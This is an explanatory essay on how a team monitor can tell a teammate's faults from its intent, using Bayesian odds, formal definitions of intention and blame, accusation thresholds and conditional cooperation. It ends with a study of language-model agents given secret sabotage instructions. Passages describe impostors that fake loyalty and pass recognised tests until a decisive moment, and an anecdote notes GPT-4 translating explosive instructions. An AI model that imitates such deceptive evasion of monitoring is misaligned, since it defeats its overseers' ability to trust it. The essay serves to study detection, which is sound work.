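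Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the agent's preferences, so this ambiguity is harmless. An observer can learn more about an agent's goal by watching it in more than one environment, provided it acts optimally in all of them. If the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans, more environments may not help.

### Do simple or plausible explanations settle it?

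One could reject the anti-rational D on the grounds that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this argument using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

A preference for simplicity would favour the three absurd pairs in the table over a realistic account of a person. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so a description of any fitting pair can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. Each of the three pairs can be built from the policy with a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify the person's biases. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much someone will pay for goods, and the effect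 seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, for which Armstrong and Mindermann give examples but no proof. It is weaker for robots than for people, since D's real planner and reward function may be a short program. But the opposite account needs only two more minus signs. If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. However, the lengths depend on the programming language, and the opposite account could be shorter in a language whose basic command is to choose the worst option.

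Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions. A could assume that a robot built to carry boxes is fairly good at achieving its goals, which rules out the anti-rational D.

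Shared assumptions can also be wrong. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults part of an agent's path as it collected components for a product, and asked them to rate how likely each of four products was to be the goal. Their ratings correlated at 0.765 with full inverse planning and at 0.916 with a model that favours easily predicted plans. People seem to consider only a few obvious plans, so they may not notice that an agent has passed up a shorter route to the goal they have in mind. The researchers designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the difference is probably smaller in everyday life.

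A reasonable prior also helps little when both explanations are plausible. For example, a robot might wait to save its battery or because it thinks it is on standby, and waiting is sensible in either case.

### When the likelihood ratio is 1

Suppose a free-riding D and a loyal D that believes it is on standby would each be idle on 95% of A's checks. If A finds D idle, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and if A finds it moving, the ratio is 0.05/0.05 = 1. If A starts with odds of 1 to 9 that D is free-riding, the odds after $n$ checks are

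$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1^n = \frac{1}{9}.$$

The closer a free-rider's behaviour is to a loyal robot's, the more observations A needs to expose it. In the earlier figures, where loyal robots took 90% of their opportunities, A needed about 104 observations to expose a free-rider that took 80%. It would need about 8,500 if the free-rider took 89%. If the free-rider also took 90%, A would learn nothing from any number of checks.

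A's suspicion can grow even when D's behaviour does not reveal its intent. Suppose A thinks D is broken with probability 50%, mistaken about its role with probability 40% and free-riding with probability 10%. D then drives across the storeroom at full speed, which rules out a fault. The probabilities become 80% for a mistake and 20% for free-riding. The probability of free-riding has doubled, but the odds of free-riding against a mistake are still 1 to 4, so A has learned nothing about which of the two is true.

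The ratio is 1 only for the behaviour A has been watching. If B broke down, D would take over B's boxes if it believed it was on standby, but would probably stay where it was if it were free-riding.

### Deliberate imitation

An impostor can also hide its intent on purpose. The impostors described by do Carmo Alves and colleagues may fake their intentions as well as block paths, and the best way to fake loyalty is to act as a loyal agent would.

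Suppose a competitor controls D and wants the loading to fail on the night the ship sails. Until then, D delivers 20 boxes an hour. If A starts with odds of 1 to 99 that D is an impostor, the odds are still 1 to 99 after D's thousandth box, because an impostor with this plan is exactly as likely to deliver each box as a loyal robot is. On the last night, D parks across the entrance to the dock. An impostor would do this with probability 0.9, say, and a loyal robot with probability 0.001, so the odds rise by a factor of 900, to about 9 to 1. A gets this strong evidence only when the ship is about to leave without its cargo.

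D's good record is evidence against other explanations, such as ordinary free-riding. Imitation also burdens the competitor, since D has to move real boxes and so helps the team until the last night. But a team that gives its most important jobs to the robots with the best records may give a patient impostor its opportunity to defect.

If D is mistaken, a well-chosen test can expose the mistake, because D doesn't adapt to A's methods. An impostor can adapt and will pass any test it recognises.

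### What it means to intend an outcome

We need a definition of intention to say what A is looking for. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

Let $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ be the utility the agent expects from action $a$, given its own beliefs. Let $\mathrm{EU}(a', O'_a)$ be what it would expect from another action $a'$ if the outcomes in the set $O'$ still came out as they would have under $a$. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing $a$ if the outcome belongs to a set $O'$ for which

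$$\mathrm{EU}(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathrm{EU}(a', O'_a),$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ meets this condition. $REF(a)$ is the set of alternatives to compare with $a$. In other words, once the agent is sure of these outcomes, it has no further reason to prefer $a$.

Suppose D rests in an aisle and knows that this leaves B stuck behind it. The table shows two versions of D with invented utilities.

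| | D wants to save its battery | D wants to delay the team |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a saved battery | 3 | 0 |
| Value of B being stuck | −1 | 2 |
| Resting | 2 | 2 |
| Carrying | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying, if the battery stayed full anyway | 3 | 0 |
| Carrying, if B got stuck anyway | −1 | 2 |
| What D intends by resting | To save its battery | To leave B stuck |

The D that wants to save its battery would carry boxes if its battery stayed full, and it would still rest if B were going to get stuck anyway. It foresees B's delay but doesn't intend it. The other D does intend the delay, but A sees the same behaviour from both.

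The definition uses sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If he wants only Rufus dead, he doesn't intend Sibella's death, since he would have planted the bomb even if it couldn't hurt her. If he wants both dead, he would have planted it to kill either one alone. Testing each death separately would then imply that he intended neither, but under the definition, which covers both deaths together, he intended both.

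An intended result must also be the one the agent wants, meaning the one with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on how we describe the case. Suppose D delays B to take B's charging slot, and B runs out of power. If we model losing the slot and running out of power as two events, D intends only that B lose the slot, but if we model them as one, D intends that B run out of power. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same ambiguity in a version of the trolley problem where the trolley stops before it kills five people only because it hits one man. Intent also depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that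 pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. It can treat an agent as intending an outcome that the agent has no influence over, and it can miss the agent's real reason for acting. In the paper's example, a program chooses videos to keep a user watching. The best result for the program is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the program can't make this happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends only the viewing that results from the user falling asleep. Ward and colleagues instead define intention separately for each set of circumstances. Under their definition, the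 program intends the viewing that its choice of videos causes, but not the viewing that would happen anyway.

Both definitions leave out side effects, but people sometimes judge side effects to be intentional. If a company chairman approves a profitable plan knowing that it will harm the environment, people tend to say he harmed it intentionally. They are less likely to say he helped it intentionally when the side effect is good, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. In law, indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Defection, meaning knowingly acting against the shared mission, is closer to indirect intent. If D rests to save its battery while knowing that B is stuck, it may therefore be a defector without directly intending any harm.

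### How people judge someone who gives nothing

These definitions assume that we know the agent's utilities and beliefs. People judge each other without this information, and psychologists have studied which cues they rely on.

Delton, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *The Psychosemantics of Free Riding*, asked whether people classify someone as a free-rider by how much they contribute or by why they contribute so little. They measured this indirectly, through memory errors. Participants learned about several people and then had to recall who had done what. If participants often confused two people, they had probably put them in the same category.

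In the first two of six experiments, participants categorized people as free-riders only if those people had exploitive intentions, even when everyone contributed the same amount. In the third, people had the same intentions but contributed different amounts. Participants didn't use the amounts to identify free-riders, although they sorted people to some extent by competence. Further experiments indicated that participants weren't just sorting people by any available difference or grouping all intentional wrongdoers together.

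Delton and colleagues explain this by the harm done by false accusations. If Jack wrongly takes Jill for a free-rider and stops cooperating, she will probably stop too, and both lose the benefits of working together for a long time. If he wrongly trusts a free-rider, he can correct the mistake when the free-rider fails to contribute again. Punishing someone who can't contribute is also wasted effort, because it won't make them contribute more. Among the Ache of Paraguay, men come home with nothing from four hunts in ten. If hunts are independent, only about 8% of hunters would succeed five times in a row, so a rule that condemned anyone who ever came home with nothing would soon condemn almost the whole group.

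The results fit this evolutionary explanation but don't establish it. The experimenters also supplied the information about intentions, so the study shows that people use it, but not that they can infer it correctly from behaviour.

Other work shows that people judge free-riders by more than their reasons. Delton, Nemirow and colleagues (2013), in *Merely Opting Out of a Public Good Is Moralized*, argue that people condemn even those who only opt out of a public good. They explain this by error management, the idea that minds lean towards the less harmful of two mistakes. In the survey experiments in *Moral judgements in social dilemmas*, people's opinion of a free-rider depended strongly on what everyone else did, and failing to give drew stronger condemnation than withdrawing all support. A monitor that learned from human judgements would pick up these tendencies.

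### Tests that can separate the explanations

Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intent into a test that an observer can run without knowing the agent's goals. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was among the agent's reasons for acting.

Researchers tested agents trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin directly in front of an agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for going there. Agents that had trained with the coin in many places did change course.

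Another demonstration used OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for medical help. When he also wrote in the message that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help.

The test is certain to give the right answer only if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its situation and changes its behaviour only when doing so is strictly better. The observer and the agent must also agree on what causes what. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee that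 he knew how to make the explosive, but it may also have revealed to GPT-4 what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

The same risk affects the tests that A could use on an idle or slow D. The table shows what A would expect to see under each explanation.

| What A does | D thinks it is on standby | D has a weak motor | D is saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
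| Tells D that it is a carrier | Starts carrying | Still carries slowly | Still rests |
| Asks D to scan the shelves in its aisle | Does it | Does it | Makes an excuse |
| Gives D a fresh battery after each trip | Still waits | Still carries slowly | Starts carrying |
| Asks D why it isn't carrying more | Cites the message that misled it | Reports the motor | Gives a reason that A can't confirm |

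A can learn more about D's intent by correcting D's information than by making a thousand checks. Suppose that, once corrected, a loyal D that was mistaken about its role starts carrying with probability 0.9, and a free-rider does so with probability 0.2. If D stays idle, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and odds of 1 to 9 that D is free-riding become 8 to 9. If D starts carrying, they fall to about 1 to 40. This assumes that D receives the message, understands it and trusts A, and that the message changes only what D believes about its role. In practice the message also reveals that A is watching, which might be enough to make a free-rider start carrying.

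A also needs to know what information D had before the correction. Pöppel and Kopp had people steer a figure through mazes. Some players saw the whole maze and its only exit, while others saw four exits and had to find out which was the right one. A player who visits the wrong exit may be exploring, but an observer who assumes that the player knew the right one will misjudge the player's goal.

Asking D to scan shelves is meant to show whether it is unable or unwilling to work. D can scan them even with a weak motor, by turning its camera and creeping along the aisle, so a weak motor would not explain a refusal. But A has to be sure that D can do the task at that moment, since an intermittent fault might return. D could also pretend to fail, or do this small task while A watches and then go back to resting.

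A fresh battery gives a selfish D less reason to avoid carrying boxes. If D gets 0.25 points for a box but uses charge it values at 0.4, it will start carrying once it values that charge at only 0.1. This works only if A is right that D was saving its battery, since D may be sparing its wheels instead. A loyal D whose old battery was failing would also speed up, and A would wrongly conclude that D was responding to an incentive. A could avoid this mistake by offering D extra points for each box instead of a fresh battery, because extra points can't fix a failing battery.

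Asking D for its reasons helps only if a free-rider would be less likely than a well-meaning teammate to give the same answer. If both kinds of D would say "I thought I was on standby" nine times out of ten, the ratio is 1 again. An answer like "C sent me the order at 10:14" is more useful because A can look for the message in the log. Diagnosis by comparing beliefs, as in the helicopter teams, depends heavily on truthful answers. D must also be able to report its own reasons accurately, and a machine that always learned from rewards may have no record of why it stopped.

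An impostor that recognises these tests can pass them all. A could stage what looks like a decisive moment, for instance by announcing that the ship sails tonight when it doesn't. If nine in ten such moments are staged and an impostor can't tell which are real, it has a 90% chance of exposing itself harmlessly the first time it acts. Staging them takes work, though, and an impostor that can check the sailing schedule won't be fooled.

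A monitor that runs no tests risks treating every low performer as an enemy. This is the objection that do Carmo Alves and colleagues make to OEATA-A.

### Does the team need to know the intent?

One view is that the team should judge only effects. The boxes are late whatever D wanted, and STEAM can give D's role to another agent without knowing why D failed. A team can even assign blame without knowing intent, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. They define the blameworthiness of an action $a$ for a bad outcome, compared with an alternative $a'$, as

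$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the bad outcome is under $a$ than under $a'$ (or 0 if it isn't more likely), $c$ is the cost of each action to the agent, and $N$ sets how much cost counts as an excuse. The overall degree of blame is the highest value across all alternatives. Suppose the truck leaves half empty with probability 0.8 if D rests and 0.3 if it carries, so $\delta = 0.5$. With $N = 10$, D's blameworthiness is 0.4 if carrying costs it 2 points more than resting. If a worn motor raises the difference to 8 points, D's blameworthiness falls to 0.1. A can calculate both figures without knowing what D intended.

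A also doesn't have to use D's own beliefs to estimate the probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that for a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, we should use the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. Likewise, if D neglects its messages, A can use the probabilities D would have had if it had read them, so D's ignorance doesn't excuse it.

The team can also try easy remedies in turn, without first determining the cause. It can repeat the message, then check the motor, then change the reward. Each remedy also tests a possible cause, and the team can stop when the boxes start moving.

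The opposing view is that effects are a poor guide to what an agent will do next. If D blocks the dock after the ship has already left, it changes nothing and has no blameworthiness for the late cargo. But a team that knew D had meant to stop the loading probably wouldn't want it there for the next ship. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, an agent can intend an outcome without being blameworthy for it. In one of their examples, a man poisons his victim, fully intending the death, but has no blameworthiness for it if he was certain that somebody would otherwise have made him kill the victim anyway. The formula has a related difficulty with groups. If each of many fishermen expects the others to overfish, each gets little blame for the collapse of the stock, since his own restraint wouldn't have prevented it.

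Intent also affects which remedies can work. Repeating a message, for example, won't change an impostor's goal. Trying remedies in turn is sensible if each failure loses a few boxes and the team will have other chances. If a single act could ruin the mission, the team can't wait to see its effect. It has to estimate intent in advance or arrange the work so that no single robot can do that much damage.

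## When suspicion justifies action

Robot A will rarely be certain why D delivers so few boxes. If A waits for certainty, a real defector keeps defecting, but if A acts on a hunch, the team may lose a sound robot. How sure A has to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### The threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that D is guilty, meaning that it is free-riding or defecting. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false accusation and $C_M$ the cost of missing a guilty teammate. If A accuses D, its expected loss is $(1-p)\,C_F$. If A does nothing, its expected loss is $p\,C_M$. Accusing D is the better choice when

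$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Suppose A accuses D by removing it from the team. If D is loyal, the team loses the 20 boxes D would have carried in the next hour. If D is a defector and stays, the team loses 40, because D also blocks the others. Removing D therefore loses fewer boxes on average when the probability that D is a defector is above 20/60, or one third. If a defector could stop the ship from being loaded and lose the team 1,980 boxes, this threshold would be 1%. The standard of 99 to 1, used earlier to count how many observations A needs, makes sense only if removing a loyal teammate loses 99 times as many boxes as keeping a defector.

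Missing a free-rider usually does less harm than missing a saboteur, because A can decide again an hour later and will have lost only the work shirked in that hour. The formula also assumes that correct decisions lose no boxes. If replacing a real defector loses 5 boxes and missing one loses 40, A should use the difference, 35, for $C_M$.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 agent in 100 is a defector, and a detector flags 95% of defectors and 5% of loyal agents. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 95 of the 100 defectors and 495 of the 9,900 loyal agents. The probability that a flagged agent is guilty is therefore

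$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 0.16.$$

This is well below one third, so A shouldn't remove D after only one flag. A second flag would raise the probability to 0.78 if the detector's errors were independent, but often they aren't, since a loyal D may have to steer around the same pallet on every trip.

When defectors are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching a few more defectors. A detector that caught every defector but still flagged 5% of loyal agents would raise the chance that a flagged agent is a defector from 16% to only 17%. One that still caught 95% of defectors but flagged only 0.5% of loyal agents would raise it to 66%.

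False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If each of ten agents tests the other nine, a round contains 90 tests. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per test and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm per round in a loyal team is $1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.60$, or about 60%. It is 11% for a team of four and 98% for a team of 20.

The team could require stronger evidence for each flag, but it would then miss more defectors. It could also act only when at least two members flag the same teammate, which cuts false alarms among the ten agents to about 3% of rounds. That figure again assumes that the members' errors are independent. If all nine observers misread the same detour, a second flag adds no evidence. Two impostors working together could also get a loyal robot removed.

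### Responses short of removal

Besides removing D or ignoring it, A can ask D for an explanation, check D's work, rely on D less, or stop cooperating with D for a time. The table compares some of these responses using the figures above and invented ones for the rest. It assumes that a check always reveals whether D is guilty and that A then acts correctly.

| Response | Loss if D is loyal | Loss if D is a defector | Expected loss at $p$ = 16% | At 40% | At 95% |
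|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 6.4 | 16 | 38 |
| Check D's next trip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Give D only non-urgent boxes | 5 | 15 | 6.6 | 9 | 14.5 |
| Remove D | 20 | 0 | 16.8 | 12 | 1 |

Checking is best when $p$ is between 5% and 90%, so a check that takes few resources raises the threshold for removal from one third to 90%. If A can't check, it should do nothing below 17%, give D less important work between 17% and 50%, and remove D above 50%.

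A also has to choose what to check. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that an employer benefits from an extra signal only if it carries information about the worker's actions that the existing signals lack. The signal may be something the worker can't control. For example, A can use B's and C's deliveries in the same hour to infer whether the aisles were crowded, which helps it judge D's effort. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm their cooperation.

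### Withdrawing cooperation for a time

If A stops helping D for a while and then resumes, a selfish D has a reason to change its behavior. The best-known strategy of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is *tit-for-tat*. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

In most jobs, cooperating isn't a single action that A can copy. A robot cooperates through a long series of drives, lifts and waits, and any one of them may be harmless or selfish depending on the situation. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such cases. Their approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, works as follows:

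1. Before the game, the agent practises against copies of itself. It learns a cooperative policy by maximising both players' total reward and a defecting policy by maximising its own.
2. In the real game, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's actions $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, it estimates what the partner gained by departing from the cooperative action $a_t^C$:

$$d_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^C).$$

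Here $Q$ is the total reward the partner can expect if both players cooperate from then on.

3. It adds these gains to a running total. While the total is below a limit $T$, it keeps cooperating.
4. Once the total passes $T$, it switches to the defecting policy for $k$ turns. It chooses $k$ so that the partner loses more than $\alpha$ times the total it gained, with $\alpha$ greater than 1.
5. It then clears the total and cooperates again.

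The agent can learn $Q$ directly, but in the experiments it estimated it by simulating the game from the current position, once with the partner's actual action and once with the cooperative one. It used its own learned policies to simulate both players.

Suppose D gains 1 point each time it takes B's turn at the charger, $T$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The third time, D's total reaches 3, which exceeds $T$, so A has to make D lose more than 4.5 points. If D loses 1 point per turn without A's help, A withholds it for 5 turns, and D ends up 2 points worse off than if it had waited its turn. A higher $T$ makes A more tolerant of its own estimation errors but lets D cheat more. A higher $\alpha$ deters D more strongly but makes each false accusation more harmful.

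Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in two games. In Coins, two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. The table gives average results in points. "Grim trigger" defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner does anything its own cooperative policy wouldn't have done.

| Strategy | Reward against itself | Reward against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
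|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger treated every unexpected action as a betrayal, so two grim trigger players did no better than two defectors. An amTFT agent ignores an unexpected action if the action doesn't raise the partner's expected reward. In another test in Coins, a selfish agent trained against amTFT learned to cooperate, while one trained against a pure cooperator learned to exploit it.

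The method detects selfish gain, so it can miss sabotage. If D gives up half a point to block B, $d_t$ is −0.5 and D's total goes down. A also has to know D's rewards. If D works for a competitor, A will calculate D's gains from the wrong rewards, and D may not care about losing A's help.

### Judging a partner by results

To use amTFT, an agent has to see its partner's actions and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a simpler method for agents that can't. The agent looks only at its own average reward and cooperates while this stays above

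$$(1-\lambda)\,\rho_{CC} + \lambda\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is what the agent would earn on average if both cooperated, $\rho_{CD}$ is what it would earn on average by cooperating with a defector, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. If these averages are 10 and 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the agent cooperates while it averages more than 8.5. A partner that has lost the agent's trust can regain it sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

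The rule works in the long run if average rewards settle to values that don't depend on how the game began. In a short game, an agent can mistake bad luck for a partner's defection, so it simulates many games in advance and bases the cooperative part of its threshold on the unluckier ones. In the researchers' Fishery game, two agents on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point but grow to be worth 3 if an agent lets them swim across to its partner. Agents that used the rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

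Another experiment changed the video game Pong so that a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. The results-based agent did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. The researchers then kept the average damage the same but made it less predictable: the other player lost 20 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a partner now did 5.7 points better by defecting against the results-based agent than by cooperating with it. Against amTFT, cooperating was still better by 2.5 points.

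Anyone who judges partners by results will also blame them for bad luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person picks one of two dice to decide how to share some money. One die usually gives an even split and the other seldom does. Someone following the results-based rule would blame a person who picked the fair die but rolled an unfair split. Human participants also relied heavily on the roll. In the storeroom, the rule would have A stop helping a D with a weak motor, even though this wouldn't make D any faster.

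Both methods are early work, tested with two players in small games. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) moved to a graph-based tit-for-tat. In a circular dilemma, A might help B, B help C and C help A, so nobody can directly repay the one who helped them. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2023), in *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents*, point out that modelling each partner becomes impractical when partners are numerous or anonymous. They instead give agents an extra reward for policies that would do well after a selfish partner had adapted to them. Always cooperating would earn little of this reward, because the partner would learn to exploit it, so the agents learn to answer defection with defection. Perera and colleagues report that these agents sustain cooperation in mixed groups and can outperform agents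 that model their opponents.

### Punishment when nobody cheated

A team that relies on deterrence may have to punish even when it knows that everyone behaved well. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed this for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm would profit from secretly producing more. The firms can see the market price, but not each other's output or demand.

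In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. While the price stays above it, each firm keeps to its small share. When the price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period, which looks like a price war, and then return to their shares. A firm that overproduces earns more at first but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, and no firm ever cheats.

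The price still falls below the trigger when demand is weak, and the firms start the price war even though they can all work out that nobody cheated. If they ignored the low price, the threat of a price war would not be credible, and each firm would profit from overproducing.

In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. A war breaks out after 40 normal weeks on average, or about once a year, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing each other although nobody has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

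Under the accusation threshold, the firms would not punish, because the probability of guilt is zero. The threshold minimises the loss in the present case, whereas the trigger price works by shaping what firms expect in later cases. Employment contracts can work the same way. In Holmström's model, the best contract cuts a worker's pay after a result that suggests low effort, even though the employer knows that the contract has already led the worker to try hard.

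This kind of punishment would only hurt a team of loyal robots, which needs no deterrent. Green and Porter's firms sell identical goods at one price, so they couldn't punish one firm alone even if they suspected it. A team with selfish members can often do better than that cartel. If A can see which robot stopped working, it can withhold help from that robot alone.

### Who does the monitoring?

Checking a teammate takes effort, so members can free-ride on checking too. Suppose four members share their output equally, and a member who checks gives up 2 units of value but saves the team 6. The checker gets back only 1.5, so nobody checks, although the team would gain 4 overall. Punishing a shirker raises the same problem.

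In the storeroom, each robot receives the whole total, so a check can be worth its cost to the robot that makes it. But one check is enough, and each robot would prefer another to make it. Say a check is worth 4 to every robot and costs 1 to whoever makes it. If the robots can't coordinate and all check with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when each expects the others to leave the job undone a quarter of the time. The probability that nobody in a team of $n$ checks is then

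$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n/(n-1)},$$

which is 6% for a pair, 16% for four robots and 21% for ten. A larger team has more potential monitors but is more likely to go unwatched.

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed giving the job of monitoring to one person with a reason to do it well. The monitor hires, directs and dismisses the others, pays them agreed wages and keeps whatever is left. In the four-member example, the monitor would keep all 6 points that a check saves, so giving up 2 points to make the check is worthwhile. Nobody has to watch the monitor, because the monitor bears the loss from careless monitoring.

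*Moral Hazard in Teams* challenges this account of why firms have owners. If owners are useful because they can take what a pay scheme withholds from the team, even shareholders who never watch anyone can help. But an owner who collects the money when a team misses its target may want it to miss. In the earlier example, the outsider received 2 when output reached 8 and took all of the output when it fell short. If the outsider pays one member 1 to shirk, output falls to 6 and the outsider keeps 5. The member ends up with 1 instead of 0.5. Economists call this incentive problem the moral hazard of budget breaking.

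The monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's model loses money when output falls, so it has no reason to pay members who shirk. But if it can withhold the wages of anyone it accuses of shirking, it keeps those wages and so profits from false accusations. It may then accuse a member it knows to be loyal.

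## Whether language-model agents notice a bad teammate

A *language-model agent* uses a language model to choose its actions and write its messages. Unless somebody adds a monitor, a team of these agents has to notice a bad member on its own. Its members have some advantages over robot A, because they can often read a log of everyone's actions and can say in words what they think is wrong.

### Three bad cooks

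In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in a simulated kitchen. The agents had 180 seconds and at most 250 actions to serve as many onion-and-tomato soups as they could. Player 1 fetched onions, player 2 fetched tomatoes, player 3 sliced them, and player 4 cooked and served. Every agent could see the map, the chat and every player's recent actions.

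In three quarters of the 720 episodes, player 2 had secret instructions to misbehave, which it did about 30% of the time. It had three versions:

- The *Reneger* agrees in the chat to do one thing and then does another.
- The *Misallocator* does useful work but takes over jobs that belong to its teammates.
- The *Disruptor* leaves half-finished ingredients on tables far from where the next cook needs them.

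The Reneger, the Misallocator and the Disruptor all stay busy, so none of them is a free-rider. A teammate can catch the Reneger by comparing a promise with the action that follows it. The teammate has to compare several players' actions with their roles to catch the Misallocator. The Disruptor's damage shows only in how slowly the soup moves through the kitchen.

The table gives the results when the loyal agents had mild instructions to point out bottlenecks. Detection means the first time a teammate named player 2, reported a breakdown or proposed a way around it.

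| Player 2 | Soups served | Step of first detection | Episodes where a teammate directed a correction at player 2 | Episodes where the same message also described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor also did the most damage and took longest to detect when the researchers used larger and smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

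### What it means to name a teammate

The high rates in the fourth column are weaker evidence of detection than they look. A simple program watched for signs of trouble, such as a stalled pot, and then prompted an agent to speak without telling it what was wrong. The agent's instructions required it to say something and to address one player by name. If it chose among its three teammates at random, five such messages would name player 2 at least once in

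$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

of episodes. A message counted if it directed a correction at player 2, but one of the corrections was "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now", which is an ordinary request to the player in charge of tomatoes. Heo and colleagues give no matching figure for teams in which player 2 was loyal, so the rate of false accusations is unknown.

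The agents had good evidence against the Disruptor. Using a script to check the logs, the researchers found that the Disruptor misplaced items on 29.6% of the relevant steps, compared with 2.1% for a loyal player 2. A single misplaced item therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 14, enough to raise the odds that player 2 is the Disruptor from 1:9 to 14:9. But the agents rarely connected a missing slice with an item that player 2 had misplaced several steps earlier. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request without adding new information.

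The Misallocator escaped blame differently, by disputing the team model. It answered complaints with questions such as "Wasn't this my job too?", and its teammates at first adjusted their own roles instead of blaming it. They became more specific only after it had intruded repeatedly.

Talking to player 2 couldn't change its behaviour, because the experiment kept its chat from affecting its actions. The team could recover only by working around it. Teams did this best with the Reneger. The speaker took over the job itself in 48.3% of corrections, and the team served soup faster after detecting the problem. Teams recovered little from the Disruptor. Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when one message both names the culprit and describes the problem. Their results fit this, but the three kinds of misbehaviour they compared also differ in how easy they are to repair. If player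 2 breaks a promise to fetch a tomato, another player can fetch one at once, whereas a stray ingredient has to be found first.

In a small pilot with five episodes per map, Heo and colleagues gave the bad agent other roles. The Disruptor's teammates detected it after 72 to 77 steps when it was player 1 or 2, but after 138 steps when it was player 3 and 118 when it was player 4. Players 3 and 4 help with fetching early in the game, so their misbehaviour can look like clumsy help. The researchers think the team blamed the early trouble on players 1 and 2, who were loyal.

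### The price of looking harder

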